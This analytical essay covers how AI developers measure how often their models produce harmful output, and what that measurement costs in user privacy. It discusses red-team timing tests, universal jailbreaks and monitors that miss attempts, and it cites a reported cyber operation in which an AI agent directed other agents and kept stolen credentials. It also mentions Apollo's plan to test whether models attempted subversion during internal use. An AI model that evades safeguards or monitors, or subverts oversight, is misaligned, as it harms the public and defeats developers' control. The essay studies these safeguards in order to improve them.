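When a company gives up zero data retention to use a new model, the developer could also compare that company's flag rate with the rate for companies whose data it has always stored. The comparison would cover only companies that agreed to storage, and anyone misusing the service might leave or behave better once storage began.

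API customers who volunteer their data may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI gives free usage to some customers who share their traffic, which lets it study API use that its ChatGPT samples don't cover. But banks with confidential records and criminals hiding their activity would both have reasons to decline, so the rate in the shared traffic, even if measured perfectly, could be higher or lower than the rate for the API as a whole.

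## How much evidence does a safety argument need, and what does it cost in privacy?

A measured rate can help a developer argue that a model is safe enough to release or to keep running. The rarer the harm, the more conversations the developer has to check, and nearly all of them are innocent people's private conversations. For the worst harms, the developer has to check tens of millions, and finding no harm in them still provides little information about a single determined attacker.

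### Where a rate enters a safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the expected harm from the model, with its safeguards, stays below a threshold. Supporting claims include that the developer will correct any growing danger within a month and that the safeguards will stay in place.

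Their main evidence is a timed test rather than a rate measured from traffic. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to get around the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers save, an attacker gains little from the model. The red team keeps working after release, so the estimate changes as people discover new tricks.

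Developers can use traffic to test some of the assumptions behind this argument, such as whether the red team's requests resemble those of real users and whether the safeguards work as well in deployment as they did in the test. For example, a developer might predict from the red team's results that harmful answers will get through in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, then check that prediction against traffic.

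Anthropic planned to use traffic in a similar way but later gave it low priority. Its May 2025 safeguards report described offline classifiers, which examine conversations afterwards and can be slower and more accurate than those that block answers in real time. Anthropic intended to use them to find jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and possibly to measure how often people discovered new ones. By its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. It judged its models' contribution to catastrophic chemical and biological risk to be "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it described included blocking classifiers, a bounty programme in which more than 100 people a month look for jailbreaks, and contractors who search the dark web for them. Anthropic again lists offline monitoring among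 the safeguards for Claude Fable 5.

A developer can justify giving priority to the bounty, because a powerful jailbreak needs fixing whether ten people have used it or a thousand. But a bounty can't show how many people are trying to misuse the model, or whether the safeguards are running everywhere. For example, testing the bioweapon filters would not have revealed that they were off for Anthropic's contractors.

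### From a rate to an estimated risk

Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers put in, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no AI model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

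Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker can use Q answers a week, and evading the safeguards for r answers takes E(r) weeks, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose six novices a year each spend ten weeks trying to make a weapon that would kill 10,000 people. Without AI, each has a 0.3% chance of success, and an unprotected model would raise this to 2%. With safeguards, they spend five of the ten weeks evading them, and the other five weeks give each a 0.5% chance. The model therefore adds 6 × (0.5% − 0.3%) = 0.012 expected successes a year, or 120 expected deaths.

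If each novice gets ten harmful answers per week of useful work, each in a separate conversation, the six of them get 300 a year. The invented service handles 3.65 billion conversations a year, so these harmful answers appear in about 0.8 of every 10 million conversations, just below a limit of one in 10 million. If the measured rate were much higher, we would know that an assumption was wrong, but not which one.

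| Situation | Harmful answers a year | Rate per 10 million conversations | Expected deaths added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 300 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Twice as many attackers | 600 | 1.6 | 240 |
| Same attackers, safeguards fail completely | 600 | 1.6 | 1,020 |

Either change doubles the rate, but the failure of the safeguards raises the added risk more than eightfold. The developer would have to read the conversations or repeat the red-team test to find out which had happened.

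The developer would also have to notice the doubling in time. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone discovered a universal jailbreak, which makes a model answer almost any question as if it had no safeguards. They therefore consider a response within a month fast enough. On the invented service, a month's 300 million conversations would contain about 25 harmful answers before the doubling and 49 after it, a clear difference if the developer could find them all. A sample of 30 million would contain two or three before and about five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

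Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success, so a precise traffic rate would remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

### Showing that a harm almost never happens

By the rule of three, a developer that wants to show a rate below one in 10 million, at 95% confidence, needs about 30 million checked conversations with no confirmed harm. This assumes that the checks catch everything. If they catch only a share s of harmful conversations, the chance that a conversation is both harmful and caught is s × p, and the number needed becomes

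n = 3 / (s × p)

Reading 30 million conversations at a minute each would take 250 people a full year, so a classifier has to check them first. The table shows how many conversations the classifier must check and, at a specificity of 99.9%, how many harmless ones it would flag for people to review.

| Share of harmful conversations caught | Conversations to check | False flags to review |
|---|---|---|
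| 100% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 33 million | 33,000 |
| 50% | 60 million | 60,000 |
| 10% | 300 million | 300,000 |

The detection rate matters only for harmful answers that have already got past the safeguards. If the developer uses the same classifier to block harmful answers and to count the ones that slip through, the count will always be zero. A separate offline classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it catches 90% of all harmful answers but only half of those the first classifier missed, the developer would need 60 million conversations. If neither classifier detects a new jailbreak, no number of clean conversations can put an upper limit on how often it works.

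A service can also meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true rate is one in 20 million and the checks miss nothing, only 22% of samples of 30 million conversations would contain no harm. For a 90% chance of an empty sample, the true rate would have to be below about one in 285 million. If reviewers find one case, the developer needs a sample of about 47 million conversations with no second case to support the same limit. The limit applies only to traffic that the developer can check.

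### One determined attacker

In its February report, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Suppose one person gets 50 such answers from the invented service in a year, each in a separate conversation. That is one in 73 million conversations, far below the limit of one in 10 million. A sample of 30 million conversations spread over the year would miss all 50 about two-thirds of the time. The developer could truthfully report meeting its target in a year when it helped someone through an entire weapons project.

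The rate would be the same if 50 curious people had each got one answer, which would be much less dangerous under Anthropic's assumption. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to link conversations from the same person over weeks, and a careful attacker will use several accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that its assumption may be wrong, since a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

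Cyberattacks can have a similarly small effect on the rate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Even thousands of conversations from one such operation would barely change a yearly average over billions of conversations. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave open the problem of attacks that happen faster than a developer can respond.

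Average rates are much better evidence about harms that are similar in size and spread across many users than about rare catastrophes. If a model gives bad advice to people in distress, halving the rate roughly halves the number of people who receive it. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from biological weapons is substantial even if attempts are rare, because a single success could be catastrophic.

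### What review costs users

The invented service's roughly 10,000 false flags a day add up to about 3.65 million a year. Someone may have to open every one to confirm that none is harmful. The flagged material is also likely to be more sensitive than average. A classifier for suicidal planning will tend to flag people writing about grief, and one for biological weapons will tend to flag unpublished research.

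More cautious safeguards can increase the number of false flags. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests so that it could be more confident they catch harmful ones. If a similar change lowered specificity on the invented service from 99.9% to 99.5%, false flags would rise to 50,000 a day.

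A second automated check can greatly reduce the number of conversations people read. Suppose a grader clears 95% of the false flags but also wrongly clears a tenth of the harmful conversations that were flagged. If the first classifier catches half of the harmful conversations, the two together catch 45%, and the developer needs about 67 million conversations instead of 60 million. But reviewers would open only about 3,300 instead of 60,000.

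Storing conversations creates further risks even if the company never reads them, because anyone who breaks into the archive can read them all. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

People may also stop asking about sensitive subjects if they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. If chatbot users react the same way, some will go without help they need, and the measured rate will change because the people who leave or reword their questions won't be a random sample of users.

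Storage also creates work for companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that regulated firms would have had to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on sensitive material to accept Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. The article adds that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

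A purpose limit, which restricts what a company may do with stored data, can reduce some of these concerns. According to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*, Anthropic said it would use the data it kept under the retention policy only for safety, and not to train its models. But such a promise does not prevent a thief from stealing the data or a court from ordering the company to hand it over.

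### Court orders on ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's deletion policy, as one did in a New York copyright case. News publishers and authors are suing OpenAI, partly over whether ChatGPT reproduces their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI no longer had to keep new logs under the order after that September.

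The publishers also wanted to examine old conversations. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The judges considered that removing those details, together with the court's confidentiality rules, gave users enough protection.

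In a copyright case, OpenAI had to provide about two-thirds as many conversations as a developer would need to show a rate below one in 10 million. Nobody had written those conversations expecting them to be used that way. A developer that stores a large random sample for safety research also risks having to hand it over, and can't know in advance who will ask for it. Deleting conversations promptly after labelling reduces this risk, unless a court has already ordered the developer to keep them.

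### Monitoring duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health and safety, and to report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to monitor their models after release. The suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging. Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators access to the model to help with this monitoring, and to make a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

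The code doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful output or a minimum sample size, so a developer could follow it without estimating prevalence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring as one source for its analysis of systemic risk, alongside model evaluations, outside research and expert advice.

EU data protection law, however, requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose, use no more of it than they need, and delete it when that purpose no longer requires it. A developer that wants to store 30 million conversations therefore needs to explain why a smaller sample, or one without names and accounts, would not be enough.

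### Ways to store or read fewer conversations

Storing only flagged conversations would shrink the hypothetical service's 30-day archive from 300 million conversations to about 327,000. The developer would lose the 100 harmful conversations a day that its classifier misses, and it couldn't relabel old traffic after changing a definition. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged conversations until someone has checked them would restore some of this evidence, but collecting a sample of 30 million at 100,000 a day would take 300 days.

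Publishing only counts keeps users' conversations from the public and avoids the leaks that written summaries can cause. For example, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic analysed from one week broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations at most, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about two to 12. A few conversations flagged by mistake could also account for the whole figure, and readers have no way to check. The original conversations also remain exposed to staff, thieves and courts unless the developer deletes them.

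Anthropic's system for letting business customers keep their own logs, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic gets an alert as well as the customer, but only the customer, who holds the encryption keys, can open the conversations. (Anthropic calls the alert record a "Safety Case", but it has nothing to do with the safety arguments described above.)

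This sends the false flags to people who already have permission to see the data, such as a bank's own security staff. Anthropic can no longer check whether an alert was correct, so it can calculate a corrected rate only if customers report their findings. The system also works better against stolen credentials than against a dishonest customer, who would see the alert and could ignore it.

Sealed hardware protects privacy further. Google uses it for the Recorder app, and Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses even from OpenAI while the model processes them. A classifier inside the hardware could still release a total, but the total would include false flags if nobody could open the flagged conversations to check them. On the invented service, 30 million conversations would produce about 30,000 flags that nobody could check. Counting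 them all as correct would give a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 times the limit the developer wants to support.

A panel of volunteers could let reviewers read everything they write. If 100,000 volunteers each had ten conversations a week, the panel would supply 30 million conversations in 30 weeks. People planning a crime would be unlikely to join, so reviewers would learn almost nothing about attackers from finding no weapons requests. The panel would be more useful for measuring how often a model deceives its users or how often a classifier flags harmless conversations, although volunteers might avoid their most private subjects.

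### Outside assessors inside companies

A developer can also let outsiders examine its evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company made such an agreement with METR because some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

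METR still can't access customer data. Its staff may be able to examine how Anthropic draws a sample, instructs its graders and calculates a rate, but they can't read the conversations to see whether the labels are right. This protects users but leaves the labels, the weakest part of many estimates, without an outside check. METR could plant synthetic harmful conversations and count how many Anthropic's process catches, which would give a rough estimate of the share s without exposing any user.

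A claim of zero harm would be hard to verify even with access to real conversations. Suppose an assessor rereads 200 of the 60,000 flags that reviewers dismissed and agrees with every decision. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the dismissals, or 900 conversations, could still be wrong. Three harmful conversations would be enough to raise the estimated rate from zero to one in 10 million. To rule that out, the assessor would have to reread nearly all 60,000, which would double the number of times a stranger opened a private conversation.

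OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The initial work covers models during training and internal use, so it won't check the rates in ChatGPT traffic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

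Apollo's assessment is closer to proving that something never happens. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's plan to test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The first is a claim of zero cases, and it is only as strong as the second. If monitors would catch half of all attempts, OpenAI would need twice as many clean sessions to support the same upper limit on the rate of attempts.

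OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

Critics consider the access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees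 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Access to employees also matters for estimating rates, because an employee may know about a gap that isn't recorded in the monitoring data, such as a group of users whose filters are off.

The terms are still an improvement for METR. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, though Anthropic says this isn't true of all its discussions. The companies also choose their own assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.
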